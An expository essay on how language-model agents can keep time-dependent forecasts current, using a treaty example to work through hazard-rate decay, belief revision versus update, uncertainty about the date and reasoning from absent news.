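# How AI agents should represent beliefs that must change merely because time passes

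## Why a belief can go out of date when nothing has been learned

Many beliefs refer to a particular time even when their wording does not mention one. "The treaty has a 30% chance" and "Lind is trade minister" both depend on when they were formed, and both can become wrong without the holder learning anything new. Such a belief is stale if it was right when formed but nobody has adjusted it for the time since. The problem is acute for language-model agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly reads instructions and results, chooses a step and carries it out with software tools. These programs have no built-in process that adjusts their beliefs as time passes.

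Suppose that on 1 January 2027 an agent estimates a 30% chance that a treaty will be signed within 12 months, that is, by 31 December 2027. On 1 July its stored estimate is still 30%. Several things may now be wrong with that number.

Less time is left. If the governments have not signed, half of their opportunities to do so have passed, and by the evening of 31 December an estimate of 30% would be far too high.

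A remembered fact may also no longer be true. Perhaps the forecast assumed that Lind, who favoured the treaty, was still trade minister, but Lind left office in April.

Or the agent may not know that it is July. If somebody starts it afresh without telling it the date, it cannot work out how much of the year remains, even if it understands treaties well.

An agent can update the shrinking deadline with arithmetic. To update its belief about the minister, it has to judge how long ministers usually stay in office, and to fill in the missing date, it needs a clock or an estimate. Updating a single stored number can require all three.

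### Degrees of belief, and what waiting does to them

Probability here means degree of belief: a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how confident an agent is. Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs*, states the two standard rules for such numbers. They must obey the axioms of probability, and they must change by conditioning. An agent that learns some evidence E, and nothing else, should move its probability for a hypothesis H to the probability that H already had given E:

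P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

In the treaty example, the agent starts with 15% on a signing in the first half of 2027, 15% on a signing in the second half and 70% on no signing that year. On 1 July it checks and finds the treaty unsigned, which eliminates the first 15%. The second half accounts for 15 of the remaining 85 points, so the new probability of a signing in 2027 is 15/85, or 17.6%.

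In the statistics of waiting times, the survival function gives the probability that an event has not happened by a given time. For the treaty, it starts at 1, falls to 0.85 at mid-year and ends at 0.70. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Measured per half-year, it is 15% in the first half and 17.6% in the second. Spreading the 30% differently over the year would give somewhat different mid-year figures.

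The agent in this calculation did learn that the treaty was unsigned on 1 July. *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization* (Bradley 2011) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum. A soldier under bombardment knows that the shelling will stop at midday but not whether he will live that long. When he looks at his watch and sees that it is midday, he learns the time and that he has survived until then, but only his survival is new information about the world. Bradley therefore opposes the view that belief change needs new rules when time merely passes.

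On 1 July, an agent that cannot hear about a signing should still give 30% to the treaty being signed at some point in 2027, now divided into 15% that it has already been signed and 15% that it will be signed later in the year. The agent should lower its estimate to 17.6% only if it knows that the treaty is still unsigned, or if the lack of news is good evidence that it is.

### Where a language-model agent keeps its beliefs

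An agent of this kind can hold the treaty belief in its weights, in its current context or in external memory. The weights are the numbers set during training. They store what the model learned from text written up to its training cutoff, such as that negotiations had begun and that Lind was minister. The training data contains little or nothing from after that date. The context is the text that the model reads when it produces an answer. It may include a forecast that a user pasted in or that the model wrote forty steps earlier. External memory is a file or database that the agent can search, and it may contain a line such as "Treaty: 30%".

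None of these updates automatically as time passes. The weights stay the same until somebody trains the model again, so a model used for a year and a half has the same beliefs about the negotiations on its last day as on its first. The context changes only when a person or a program adds or removes text. A line giving today's date is right only on the day that software writes it, so by the end of a week-long task it is several days out of date. The note in the file is the same in January as in December. Unless a scheduled program rewrites it, the agent has to account for the elapsed time when it reads the note.

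A note may include the date it was written, but a fact in the model's weights usually has no date, because training blends text from many years. The belief "Lind is trade minister" may come from articles much older than the training cutoff.

### "By", "on" and "within"

Small differences in a question's wording determine whether its probability should change as time passes. "Will the governments sign by 31 December 2027?" is a by-date question. Its deadline is fixed, so each day without a signing leaves fewer days on which the governments could sign, and the probability falls if no other news arrives.

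The question "Will they sign on 31 December 2027?" is different. Suppose the governments have announced a ceremony for that day and the agent thinks it 30% likely that they will go through with it. If June passes without a signature, the probability should stay at 30%, because nobody expected one in June. It should change only when there is news. If the governments can instead sign on any day, and the agent spreads the 30% evenly over the year, the last day gets about 0.08%. That figure rises slowly as the earlier days pass without a signature, reaching about 0.12% on the final morning.

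The window for "Will they sign the treaty within a year?" depends on when the question is asked. In January 2027 the window ends in December 2027, and on 1 July it ends in June 2028. If the hazard rate stays constant and the treaty is still unsigned in July, the right answer is 30% both times. But if an agent stores "30% within a year" without the date of writing, a reader in July will think the window ends six months later than the forecaster meant. Writing "by 31 December 2027" instead of "within a year" removes the ambiguity.

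The probability that one event will happen before another follows no general rule as time passes. The probability that the governments will sign before Lind leaves office can rise, fall or stay the same while neither event happens, depending on which was more likely to happen early.

### Revising a belief and updating it

The minister raises a different difficulty, because "Lind is trade minister" can be true in March and false in May. Katsuno and Mendelzon gave the standard account of this difficulty in *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It* (1991). They distinguish two ways of changing a knowledge base, which is a stored set of sentences that a program treats as true. Revision takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, while update brings the knowledge base into line with a world that has changed. In the version of the paper in Gärdenfors's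 1992 volume *Belief Revision*, they give "increase Joe's salary by 5%" as a typical update and argue that rules devised for revision need drastic modification before they can describe updates.

The choice between revising and updating a belief also affects other beliefs. Suppose an agent has recorded that Lind is trade minister. Lind attended a meeting in March, so the agent also recorded that the trade minister attended. The agent now reads that Moreau is trade minister. If the first record was wrong from the start, the agent should revise it, and the claim that the trade minister attended the meeting becomes doubtful too. If Lind has left office since the meeting, the agent should update its belief about who is minister and keep its record of the meeting.

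On a common account, revision keeps the most plausible of the old possibilities that fit the new fact. Update, as *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes it, instead takes each possible state of the world separately and works out how that state would have changed.

An agent often cannot tell which operation it needs. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* raises this objection with the example of a bird called Tweety. A reasoner that discovers Tweety has a broken wing cannot in general judge from the observation alone whether the wing broke recently or the earlier belief that it was sound was mistaken. The age of the earlier belief helps, because a contradiction with yesterday's note about the minister suggests an error in one of the sources, whereas a contradiction with a four-year-old note suggests that the minister has changed.

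Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, trace much of the distinction between revision and update to language. They argue that revision can handle a changing world as long as the propositions are static, meaning that their truth values never change. "At time 0 the block is on the table" is static, unlike "The block is on the table", which can become false when the block moves. When they replaced every proposition with a family of dated ones, a system that had followed Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules for update came very close to satisfying the rules for revision. They also found that update rests on a strong unstated assumption, that observations are always explained by recent changes. But an agent whose information about ministers is two years old has no good reason to assume that Moreau took over last week.

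Their analysis is a reason to include dates in an agent's beliefs. "Lind was trade minister on 3 March 2026" does not expire, but the agent must still estimate how strongly it supports the claim that Lind is trade minister today, and that depends on the kind of fact. In *A Stochastic Belief Change Framework with an Observation Stream*, Rens proposes giving each observation a period for which it can be expected to hold, such as about four hours for rain in Cape Town or about seven days for a neighbour's urgent need of a dentist. After that, the observation serves only as a default assumption, which newer information overrides. Rens concedes that the abrupt switch is a simplification and that "My dentist is Dr. Oosthuizen" has no obvious expiry date.

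"By 31 December 2027" already contains its date, which is why ordinary conditioning was enough for the treaty.

### Losing track of the date

An agent that writes dates into its beliefs still needs to know the current date. Philosophers call beliefs about one's own position in the world, including in time, self-locating beliefs. Conditioning handles some changes in these beliefs badly. *Self-Locating Beliefs* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives the example of a professor who is certain at about 11:30 that it is not yet noon. He should lose that certainty as the minutes pass, but conditioning never lowers a probability of 1.

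One remedy is to move the old beliefs forward in time before conditioning on anything new. In *Belief update*, Schwarz gives the example that after 24 hours, an agent's probability for "it is Monday" should equal its earlier probability for "it is Sunday". If the agent was certain it was Sunday and now thinks it 80% likely that one day has passed and 20% likely that two have, it should give Monday a probability of 80%.

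Schwarz imagines a patient about to enter a coma who is 90% confident of waking after a week and 10% confident of waking after a day. The patient knows that, either way, it will feel as if only a day or two has passed. The feeling is therefore no evidence of how long the coma lasted, and the patient should stay 90% confident that it lasted a week. A rule that shifts the patient's old beliefs forward by the time that seems to have passed would instead make the patient confident that the coma lasted only a day. An agent restarted from fixed weights is in a comparable position if its training text makes the last months before its training cutoff seem like the present.

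Uncertainty about today's date affects the answer to every question about whether something will happen by a given date. If an agent knows that the treaty is unsigned and, given that, thinks today is equally likely to be 1 January or 1 July, it should answer 23.8%, the average of the 30% it would give on 1 January and the 17.6% it would give on 1 July.

### How a decline can be predictable

The falling probability that the treaty will be signed seems to violate the martingale property, which says that today's probability equals the average of the probabilities an agent expects to hold later, each weighted by how likely the agent is to hold it. In January, the agent can already calculate that its probability will be 17.6% in July if the treaty is still unsigned, so it should apparently lower its probability at once.

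But July has another branch. There is a 15% chance that the governments will have signed by then, in which case the probability will be 1. The average over both branches is

0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.176 = 0.30

which is where the agent started. The decline is predictable only on the branch where nothing happens. In January the agent can be 85% sure that its probability will be lower in July, because a likely loss of 12.4 points balances an unlikely gain of 70. Lowering the number in advance would be a mistake. An agent that quoted 17.6% in January would think it fair to sell, for 17.6 cents, a ticket paying a dollar if the governments sign, and would lose 12.4 cents per ticket on average.

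An agent that plans to keep saying 30% until a signature appears violates the martingale property. Its average probability for July is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.30, or 40.5%, well above the 30% it holds in January. To satisfy the property, its probability must fall if no signature has appeared by July. The property also constrains how much beliefs should move in general, and *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives statistical tests from such constraints.

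As time passes without an event, the chance that it will happen by a deadline can fall while the chance that it will happen in the next interval rises. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) describe a tourist who reaches a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. There is a 60% chance that the bus still runs, and if it does, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. If no bus has come by 11:45, the chance that one will come at all has dropped to 43%, but the chance of one in the next five minutes has risen from 10% to 14%. At 11:55 both are 20%. The treaty is the same problem with two intervals. After the first half-year, the chance for the whole period has fallen from 30% to 17.6%, and the chance for the coming half-year has risen from 15% to 17.6%. The near-term chance rises because the probability is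 spread evenly over the period; with a constant hazard rate it would stay level.

Falk and colleagues also describe how Raphael Falk, a geneticist, waited for a call that his dean might make between 10 and 11 in the morning. He was examining fruit flies, which he had to put to sleep one bottle at a time, and they would wake and fly off if the telephone interrupted him. As the hour passed, he rightly thought it less and less likely that the dean would ring, and he was also right to grow more and more reluctant to open another bottle.

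## Calculating how a "by date X" probability falls

Splitting the year into two halves gave a fall from 30% in January to 17.6% in July. An agent needs a probability for any day, and it can calculate the probabilities for all days when it makes the forecast. The result is a prediction curve, which gives the probability to hold on each future day if the event has still not happened.

To calculate the probability for a given day, the agent classifies the question, chooses a shape for the hazard rate, fits that shape to its current probability, and reads the value for that day off the resulting curve. The curve applies only while the agent knows that the event has not happened. If the agent has merely heard no news of the event, it needs a further step.

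### Classifying the question

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) distinguishes time-varying events, which are unscheduled and can happen at many different times, from time-fixed events, whose outcome arrives at a scheduled moment. A "by date X" probability needs to follow a falling curve only if the event is time-varying. Predicting which of two events will come first requires a separate calculation.

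The probability should fall only over days when the event could have happened, and the preposition in the question is an unreliable guide to which days those are. "Will Lind still be trade minister on 31 December?" contains "on", but Lind could leave on any day, so each day in office uses up one opportunity to leave. Unless ministers come back, this is the same question as "Will Lind leave by 31 December?" with the answers reversed, so the agent should calculate the falling probability of departure and subtract it from 1. "Will the central bank cut rates by 31 December?" contains "by", but if the bank has only one meeting left this year, the probability should stay flat until that meeting.

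### The constant-hazard rule

Let S(t) be the survival function, with t counted from the day of the forecast, and let D be the deadline. An agent that reaches time t and knows that nothing has happened should condition on that:

P(event by D, given none by t) = (S(t) − S(D)) / S(t) = 1 − S(D) / S(t)

The numerator is the probability that the event happens between t and D, and the denominator is the probability that it has not happened by t. The formula works however the hazard varies over time.

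The simplest shape is a constant hazard rate, λ, for which S(t) = e^(−λt). If the agent's original probability is p, then S(D) = e^(−λD) = 1 − p. The chance of getting through the remaining time without the event is e^(−λ(D − t)), which is 1 − p raised to the power (D − t)/D. The rule is therefore

new p = 1 − (1 − p)^(time left / original time)

The hazard rate cancels out, so the agent needs only the stored probability, the date it was formed, the deadline and today's date. For the treaty, the rule gives 1 − 0.70^(6/12), or 16.3%, after six months; 1 − 0.70^(3/12), or 8.5%, after nine months; and 2.9% with one month left.

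The 16.3% is a little below the 17.6% from spreading the probability evenly over the year. A constant hazard puts slightly more of the 30% in the first half (16.3 points against 13.7), because the governments can sign in the second half only if they have not signed in the first.

With a constant hazard, a small probability falls almost linearly, so multiplying it by the fraction of time left is accurate enough. A 3% forecast falls to 1.51% at the halfway point, and simple halving gives 1.5%. For high probabilities, this shortcut gives a result that is much too low. A 90% forecast falls to 68.4% at the halfway point, but halving it would give 45%.

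When news changes the probability, the agent restarts the calculation from the new probability and the time remaining. If the governments announce a final round of talks on 1 July and the agent raises its probability to 25%, it applies the rule again with 25% as the starting probability and six months as the original time.

### Back-loaded and front-loaded hazards

The hazard often rises or falls over time. The usual way to model this is the Weibull distribution, whose survival function is S(t) = e^(−b·t^k). Its hazard rate is b·k·t^(k−1), where b sets the overall level of risk. The hazard rises with time if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1 and is constant if k equals 1.

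Fitting it takes one substitution. The original probability fixes b, because 1 − p = e^(−b·D^k). Putting that into the general formula gives

new p = 1 − (1 − p)^(1 − (t/D)^k)

With k = 1 this is the constant-hazard rule again. The treaty forecast behaves very differently under three values of k:

| Months passed without a signature | Back-loaded (k = 3) | Constant (k = 1) | Front-loaded (k = 0.5) |
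|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 23.5% | 16.3% |
| 6 | 26.8% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 9 | 18.6% | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| 11 | 7.9% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

All three agents agreed in January. By July, one thinks a signing is nearly three times as likely as another does, though none has made an arithmetic mistake or missed any news.

Few people, and probably few language models, have a direct sense of what k should be, so it is easier to ask for a second probability. Suppose the agent gives 30% for a signing by the end of December and 10% for one by the end of June. Then S is 0.90 at mid-year and 0.70 at the end of the year. If nothing has been signed by the start of July, the probability of a signing by the end of December is 1 − 0.70/0.90, or 22.2%, whatever the shape of the curve. The two original probabilities also imply a k of about 1.76, which determines the rest of the curve and gives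 13.2% at the end of September if there is still no signing.

Unlike the constant-hazard rule, the Weibull formula depends on the age of the process, which may have begun before the forecast. If the process was already of age s when the agent made the forecast, and t and D are also measured from the start of the process, the exponent becomes (D^k − t^k)/(D^k − s^k). If the treaty talks had been running for a year by January 2027, for example, the July figure is 21.0% instead of 26.8% for k = 3, and 15.1% instead of 9.9% for k = 0.5. An agent that measures age from the date of each forecast will exaggerate the effect of a rising or falling hazard.

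### What is known about the shapes

Simon's *Interpreting the Shapes of Hazard Functions in Survival Analysis* gives physical examples of each. Smoke-alarm batteries wear out, so their hazard rises. Many electronic systems either fail early or last a long time, which is why manufacturers run them for 48 hours before shipping. Radon loses about 17% of its atoms a day however old the sample is. Human mortality is high just after birth, drops, and climbs again in old age, a pattern statisticians call a bathtub.

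The evidence is thinner for political and social events, and is best for negotiations that have a deadline. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) summarises bargaining experiments in which most agreements came in the final seconds and the parties made concessions faster as time ran out. It also cites work in which between a third and more than half of negotiations failed. A back-loaded hazard therefore describes the timing of a deal if one is reached, but isn't evidence that a deal is likely.

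A deadline justifies a rising hazard only if it binds the negotiators. In the treaty question, k = 3 or higher is reasonable if a negotiating mandate expires on 31 December 2027. But a forecaster may have picked that date for convenience, in which case it gives the governments no reason to hurry. The hazard may still rise at first for a different reason. If officials must finish the text and win cabinet approval before anyone can sign, a signing in the first weeks is close to impossible.

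A constant hazard suits accidents whose causes do not build up or wear off, such as a collision in steady traffic. It does not suit all accidents, because the hazard rises for a worn machine and may fall for a newly installed one.

Ceasefires are the usual example of a front-loaded hazard. *Decay Functions*, a post about the design of an AI forecasting bot, assumes that a ceasefire is most likely to collapse in its first days or weeks. In its example, a 40% chance of collapse within a year drops to "10% or lower" after six quiet months. The pattern is plausible, but the post offers no data for it, and the example requires a hazard that falls steeply. A constant hazard would leave 22.5%, and k = 0.5 would leave 13.9%. Reaching 10% requires a k of about one third, which puts five sixths of the year's risk in the first six months.

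A falling hazard is better documented for software vulnerabilities. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) fits a Weibull distribution to the time until attackers exploit a known flaw, and treats the hazard as falling after disclosure. The official catalogue records some attacks only after they happen, and this delay is one of two biases that make the fitted decline gentler than the true one.

The most relevant measurements for by-date questions come from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens by a deadline. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, fitted constant hazards to the time between a market's opening and its event. The fit was adequate for 18 military and geopolitical markets but failed for 16 markets on regulatory decisions, which mixed scheduled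 announcements within two days with formal deliberations of one to more than five months.

These samples are small and include only markets whose event happened. Leaving out the other markets makes hazards look too high, so an agent should not reuse the fitted rates, such as half of the geopolitical events happening within about three days. The deadlines also cut off long waits, which can distort the fitted shape.

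*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) pooled a larger sample of 57 markets of several kinds and found that a Weibull curve fitted clearly better than a constant hazard. Among the 22 markets on formal regulatory decisions, the largest single category, the constant hazard fitted better and a statistical test rejected the Weibull. Mixing events with different constant hazards can produce this pattern. The fast events happen early, so the cases still open are increasingly the slow ones, and the pool's hazard appears to fall even if no individual hazard does. A similar effect arises when an agent does not know the rate of a single event. To avoid mixing different kinds of events, an agent should fit a shape to events of one kind, though 22 cases is not many for that.

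### Scheduled decision days

A smooth curve is wrong for an event that can happen only on particular days. If the governments can sign only at four quarterly meetings, each equally promising, the probability should stay at 30% until the first meeting, then drop to 23.5%, 16.3%, 8.5% and finally zero as each meeting passes without a signing. These values match the constant-hazard curve after each meeting, but between meetings the passage of time should not change the agent's estimate.

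Differences between days matter more. Suppose the leaders meet at a summit on 20 November 2027, and the agent gives a 25% chance that they will sign there if they have not signed before. A signing on an ordinary day has a constant hazard, which amounts to a 6.7% chance over the year. Multiplying the chances of no signature gives 0.75 × 0.933 = 0.70, which matches the original 30% chance of a signature. To get the curve, the agent lowers the ordinary-day chance as time passes and keeps the summit chance at 25% until the summit is over.

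The probability of a signing is 27.5% on 1 July and still 25.6% on 19 November, the eve of the summit. If the summit ends without a signing, it drops to 0.8%. An agent that applied the constant-hazard rule to the whole 30% would estimate 4.0% on 19 November, about a sixth of the correct figure. After a summit with no signing, the same 4.0% would be five times too high.

Knowing an event's date also means that forecasters only have to predict its outcome. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) compared Polymarket prices before 51 central-bank rate decisions and 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen. One day ahead, traders gave the correct outcome at least a 50% chance for all 51 bank decisions, but for only 56% of the geopolitical events that already had a contract trading. For strikes and ceasefires, the median price was 32%. Part of the gap may come from central banks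 signalling their intentions, but traders betting on a strike had to predict both whether it would happen and whether that would be before the contract expired.

*Decay Functions* describes this kind of hazard with the example of a military exercise that could turn into an attack but stops being a threat once it ends. The paper leaves such hazards out of its bot because an AI could too easily over-react to events. That worry is reasonable when a model makes up the dates, but the risk is much lower with a published calendar of central-bank meetings or court hearings, which the agent can look up.

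### When one event must come before another

The answer to "Will the governments sign before Lind leaves office?" depends on two events, the signing and Lind's departure, and as time passes without either, fewer chances remain for each. Suppose the governments have a 30% chance of signing at a summit in March 2027. In June, Lind faces a confidence vote and has a 40% chance of losing office. The governments have another 30% chance of signing at a second summit in September, and Lind retires in December if still in office. Nothing else can lead to a signing or remove Lind, and the chances are independent.

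In January, the probability that the signing comes first is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.30, or 42.6%. If the March summit fails, the probability drops to 18%, because the signing now requires Lind to survive the June vote and the second summit to succeed. If Lind survives, it rises to 30%. If the September summit fails too, it drops to zero. The probability falls, rises and falls again, each time because the awaited event did not happen.

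There is a compact rule for hazards that act continuously. Let q be the current probability that the signing comes first. While neither event happens, q rises if

q × (hazard of Lind leaving) > (1 − q) × (hazard of signing)

and falls if the inequality goes the other way. If both hazards are constant, the two sides are equal and q stays put. With a 3% monthly hazard of signing and a 2% monthly hazard of departure, it is 60% for as long as both remain possible. By choosing the two hazards suitably one can produce any smooth curve between 0 and 1, so an agent cannot apply a standard decay to such a question. It has to estimate both hazards, then add up, over all future days, the chance that neither event has happened yet multiplied by the chance of a signing that day.

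### Subtracting without dividing

The bot in *Decay Functions* divides a forecast's probability among the periods before the deadline, subtracts the share for the time that has passed, and reports what remains. For a debt-ceiling deal, *Decay Functions* suggests assigning about 10% of the probability to the first eleven months, 35% to the final two weeks except the last day, and 55% to the last day.

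An agent estimates a 70% chance of a deal by date X, with a tenth of that probability, or 7 points, falling in the first eleven months. If those months pass without a deal, the probability falls to 67.7%. This is the remaining 63 points divided by S(t), the chance of no deal in that time, which is 93%. Subtracting the 7 points without dividing by S(t) gives 63%, which is too low.

An agent that plans to say 63% if there is no early deal violates the martingale property, which requires its probability today to equal the expected value of its later probability. There is a 7% chance of an early deal, which would raise the probability to 1, and a 93% chance of no early deal. The expected later probability is therefore 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.63, or 65.6%, but the agent says 70% today. Replacing 63% with 67.7% brings the expected value to 70%.

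Checking the endpoints does not catch this mistake, because subtraction alone gives the right answer on the first day, before any probability has been used up, and at the deadline, when none is left. Perhaps that is why the mistake also appears in more formal work. In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko states the correct conditional probability but then adopts a baseline price that omits the division. As printed, the final version of that baseline has a second error, which an endpoint check would have caught: it starts at zero and rises to the opening price. The adjusted scores built on this baseline are unsafe to use.

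The size of the error from subtraction depends on how much probability has been used up. The correct answer is the subtracted one divided by 1 minus the probability used up, so the error is small when little has been used. Halfway through the year, a 3% forecast spread evenly over it should be 1.52%, and subtraction gives 1.5%. The treaty forecast, spread the same way, should be 17.6%, but subtraction gives 15%. A 90% forecast should be 81.8%, but subtraction gives 45%.

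In the debt-ceiling example, 45% of the original 70 percentage points has passed without a deal by the morning of the last day. Subtracting that share leaves 38.5%, so the bot would call a deal unlikely. The correct probability is 56.2%, and the last day is the most likely day for a deal.

The post's setting for constant hazards has a second flaw that partly hides the first. It lowers the probability in a straight line, which is wrong for both a constant hazard and an even spread. For the treaty at six months, this gives 15%, too close to the correct 16.3% for anyone to notice the error. But the same setting lowers a 90% forecast to 45% halfway to the deadline, when the correct figure for a constant hazard is 68.4%.

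### Can an agent use a constant hazard by default?

Forecasters on public forums have proposed having software do this arithmetic. A forecasting platform could offer a button that applies a chosen type of decay. Software could also lower forecasts on a schedule until a news search finds something, then alert the forecaster. A more ambitious proposal is to have forecasters submit a whole prediction curve, so they don't have to return every week to lower the forecast by a point. With curves, a platform can also score forecasts on every day the question is open and combine forecasts made at different times. If one person said 30% in January and another said 20% in April, the plain average in July is 25%. Moving both forecasts along constant-hazard curves to July before averaging gives 16.3% and 13.8%, which average 15.1%.

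A constant hazard is often enough, according to the same proposals. It requires no judgement beyond the original probability, and a more elaborate model may give nearly the same curve. The worked example is a forecast from 2022 of whether Vladimir Putin would stay in power until August 2030. The elaborate model combines a risk of death that starts at 2% a year and grows by about a tenth annually, a coup risk that starts at 5% and falls to 1% within two years, and a steady 3% for everything else. If he is still in power halfway through the eight years, this model gives a 23.6% chance that he leaves in the second half. A constant hazard with the same total risk over the eight years gives 23.9%.

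That agreement arose because one hazard was rising while another fell, and the two roughly cancelled. Nothing cancels in the treaty example with k = 3, where the constant-hazard rule gives 16.3% in July and the correct figure is 26.8%. An agent that never updated would still report 30%, which is closer. In the summit example, 30% is also closer than the rule's 16.3% in July, since the correct figure is 27.5%. For a front-loaded hazard, the constant rule lowers the probability too slowly but is still far better than not updating. *Decay Functions* calls a constant hazard the most conservative default because it assumes no knowledge of timing, but for events concentrated near a deadline it can be less accurate than leaving the probability unchanged.

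Market data support the default of a constant hazard more strongly than these constructed cases do. In *ForesightFlow* (2026), an earlier paper in the same project, Nechepurenko had adopted it as "a deliberately weak baseline", but it proved hard to beat. Fan and colleagues collected 282 sets of Polymarket contracts, each covering one geopolitical event with different deadlines, and separated what the prices implied about whether the event would happen from what they implied about when. On timing, the traders' prices reduced the error by only 9% compared with a constant hazard, with an uncertainty interval from −7% to 26%. A Weibull curve fitted to other conflicts did worse than the constant hazard. So when an agent has no special information about an unscheduled geopolitical event, a general-purpose curve learned from past events is no improvement on a constant hazard.

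An average over many conflicts can still hide large errors in one of them. On 21 February 2026, according to the same data, traders gave a 20% chance of a US strike on Iran by the end of February, 63% by the end of March and 75% by the end of December. Those prices imply a daily hazard of about 3% in the first week, 2.5% in March and 0.14% for the rest of the year. They also imply that if no strike came by the end of March, the chance of one by the end of December would be 1 − 0.25/0.37, or 32%. An agent that had stored only the 75% and applied the constant-hazard rule would have put that chance at 70%.

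The strike came on 28 February, so neither figure was tested. But one intermediate probability would have been enough to avoid a gap of that size. An agent can estimate one when it makes the forecast, then assume a constant hazard between the dates for which it has estimates. Fan and colleagues interpreted their contracts in the same way. When they used the prices to warn of an event within seven days, this method gave better warnings than the single nearest contract, and a machine-learning model trained on other conflicts did not improve on it.

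## When hearing nothing is evidence, and when it is not

The falling curve applies only if the agent knows the treaty is still unsigned. Usually an agent knows only that no report of a signing has reached it. How far this silence should lower the probability depends on how likely a report would have been if the governments had signed.

An agent that has followed the news every day and heard of no signing by 1 July should be close to the constant-hazard figure of 16.3%. An agent that has run on a server with no outside connection should stay at 30%, with part of that probability now assigned to a signing it has missed. Most agents fall between these two cases.

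### The reporting-chance formula

Let d be the chance that the agent would have heard by time t if the event had happened. Let F(t) = 1 − S(t) be the chance, as judged when the agent made the forecast, that the event happens by time t. The agent hears nothing by time t if the event has not happened, which has probability S(t), or if it has happened and the agent missed it, which has probability (1 − d) × F(t). The total probability of hearing nothing is therefore 1 − d × F(t).

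Two of the cases that fit the silence make the answer to the by-date question "yes": the event happened unreported, or it will happen between now and the deadline D. Adding their probabilities and dividing by the probability of silence gives

P(event by D, given silence at t) = 1 − S(D) / (1 − d × F(t))

If d is 1, this is the ordinary conditional formula. If d is 0, the denominator is 1 and the forecast never moves. For the treaty with a constant hazard, the results are:

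| Reporting chance d | 1 July: already signed | 1 July: will sign later in 2027 | 1 July: total | End of 31 December: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3% | 13.7% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 8.9% | 14.9% | 23.8% | 17.6% |
| 0.8 | 3.8% | 15.7% | 19.5% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 0% |

The last column assumes that d stays the same all year. When the deadline passes, an agent with d = 0.8 still assigns a 7.9% probability to the treaty having been signed without the agent hearing about it. Waiting longer will not lower that probability unless late reports are still possible.

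These figures satisfy the martingale property. With d = 0.8, the agent had a 13.1% chance of hearing about a signing by July, so the expected value of its July probability was 0.131 × 1 + 0.869 × 0.195 = 0.30. The formula assumes that reports of a signing are never false.

One forum proposal for prediction curves recommends the falling curve to a forecaster who has missed, or not bothered to look for, any information since the forecast. This works on a forecasting platform that closes a question as soon as the event occurs, because a forecaster who has read nothing for six months can still tell from the open question that the event has not happened. It is wrong for the agent on the disconnected server, which does not know whether the treaty is still unsigned.

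### Estimating the reporting chance

The philosopher Sandy Goldberg, writing in the Illinois Times, describes the "no news shortcut", the reasoning that if something were true, I would have heard about it. He gives the Eiffel Tower as a safe example: if nobody has told you that it collapsed, it probably hasn't. A friend of his used the same reasoning to deny that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply, but news outlets had reported little about the fall. Anyone who uses the shortcut assumes that the facts are easy to observe, that competent reporters would publish them and that the reports would reach them. Goldberg calls this dependable supply of reports epistemic coverage, and *The epistemology of absence-based inference* builds its account of reliable inference from absence on that idea.

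For an agent, d is the product of the probabilities of the links, each conditional on the earlier links having held. Suppose a signing would become public with probability 0.99, the agent's search tool would cover a report of it with probability 0.95, the agent's query would return that report with probability 0.9, and the agent would open and read it with probability 0.95. Although each probability is at least 0.9, their product is 0.80, which makes the July forecast 19.5% instead of 16.3%.

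The last link can be much weaker than that. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on 50 outdated claims about sport. When the model gemma-4-31b had to find the relevant Wikipedia page in a menu of search results, it endorsed the outdated claim 14 times, each time without opening any page. It never did so when the same page was placed in its prompt. An agent like this may record that it searched and found nothing new, even though a page in its search results reported the change.

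Language models also misjudge how much their evidence covers. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell when something missing from a record was truly absent and when it was merely unknown. For example, the question might be whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. The answer "no" is justified if the phrase is missing from a full index of the conference's titles, but not if it is missing only from the top 20 results of a keyword search or from a complete index of the main track. Models from three families often recognised complete evidence that was not labelled as complete, but they also treated partial evidence as if it covered the whole question. Changing the prompt mostly replaced this error with the opposite one, answering "unknown" when the record justified "no".

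A forecaster can use evidence that is insufficient under this test. For example, twenty search results that don't mention a signing are weak evidence that none took place, and the forecaster can represent this with an intermediate value of d.

### Searches that find nothing

An agent that suspects its first search was weak can search again. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent looking for a requirement in old records. The requirement is there with some probability, and if it is, each search finds it with a fixed chance, independently of the others. If it isn't there, every search fails. In the treaty case, let r be the chance that a signing would have left a report within the tool's reach and α the chance that one search finds such a report. After k searches,

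d = r × (1 − (1 − α)^k)

With r = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the treaty's probability is 25.1% after one failed search on 1 July and 21.0% after three. Further searches cannot lower it below 19.5%, because they all draw on the same sources. In practice it stops falling sooner, since an agent that rephrases one query tends to miss the same documents each time.

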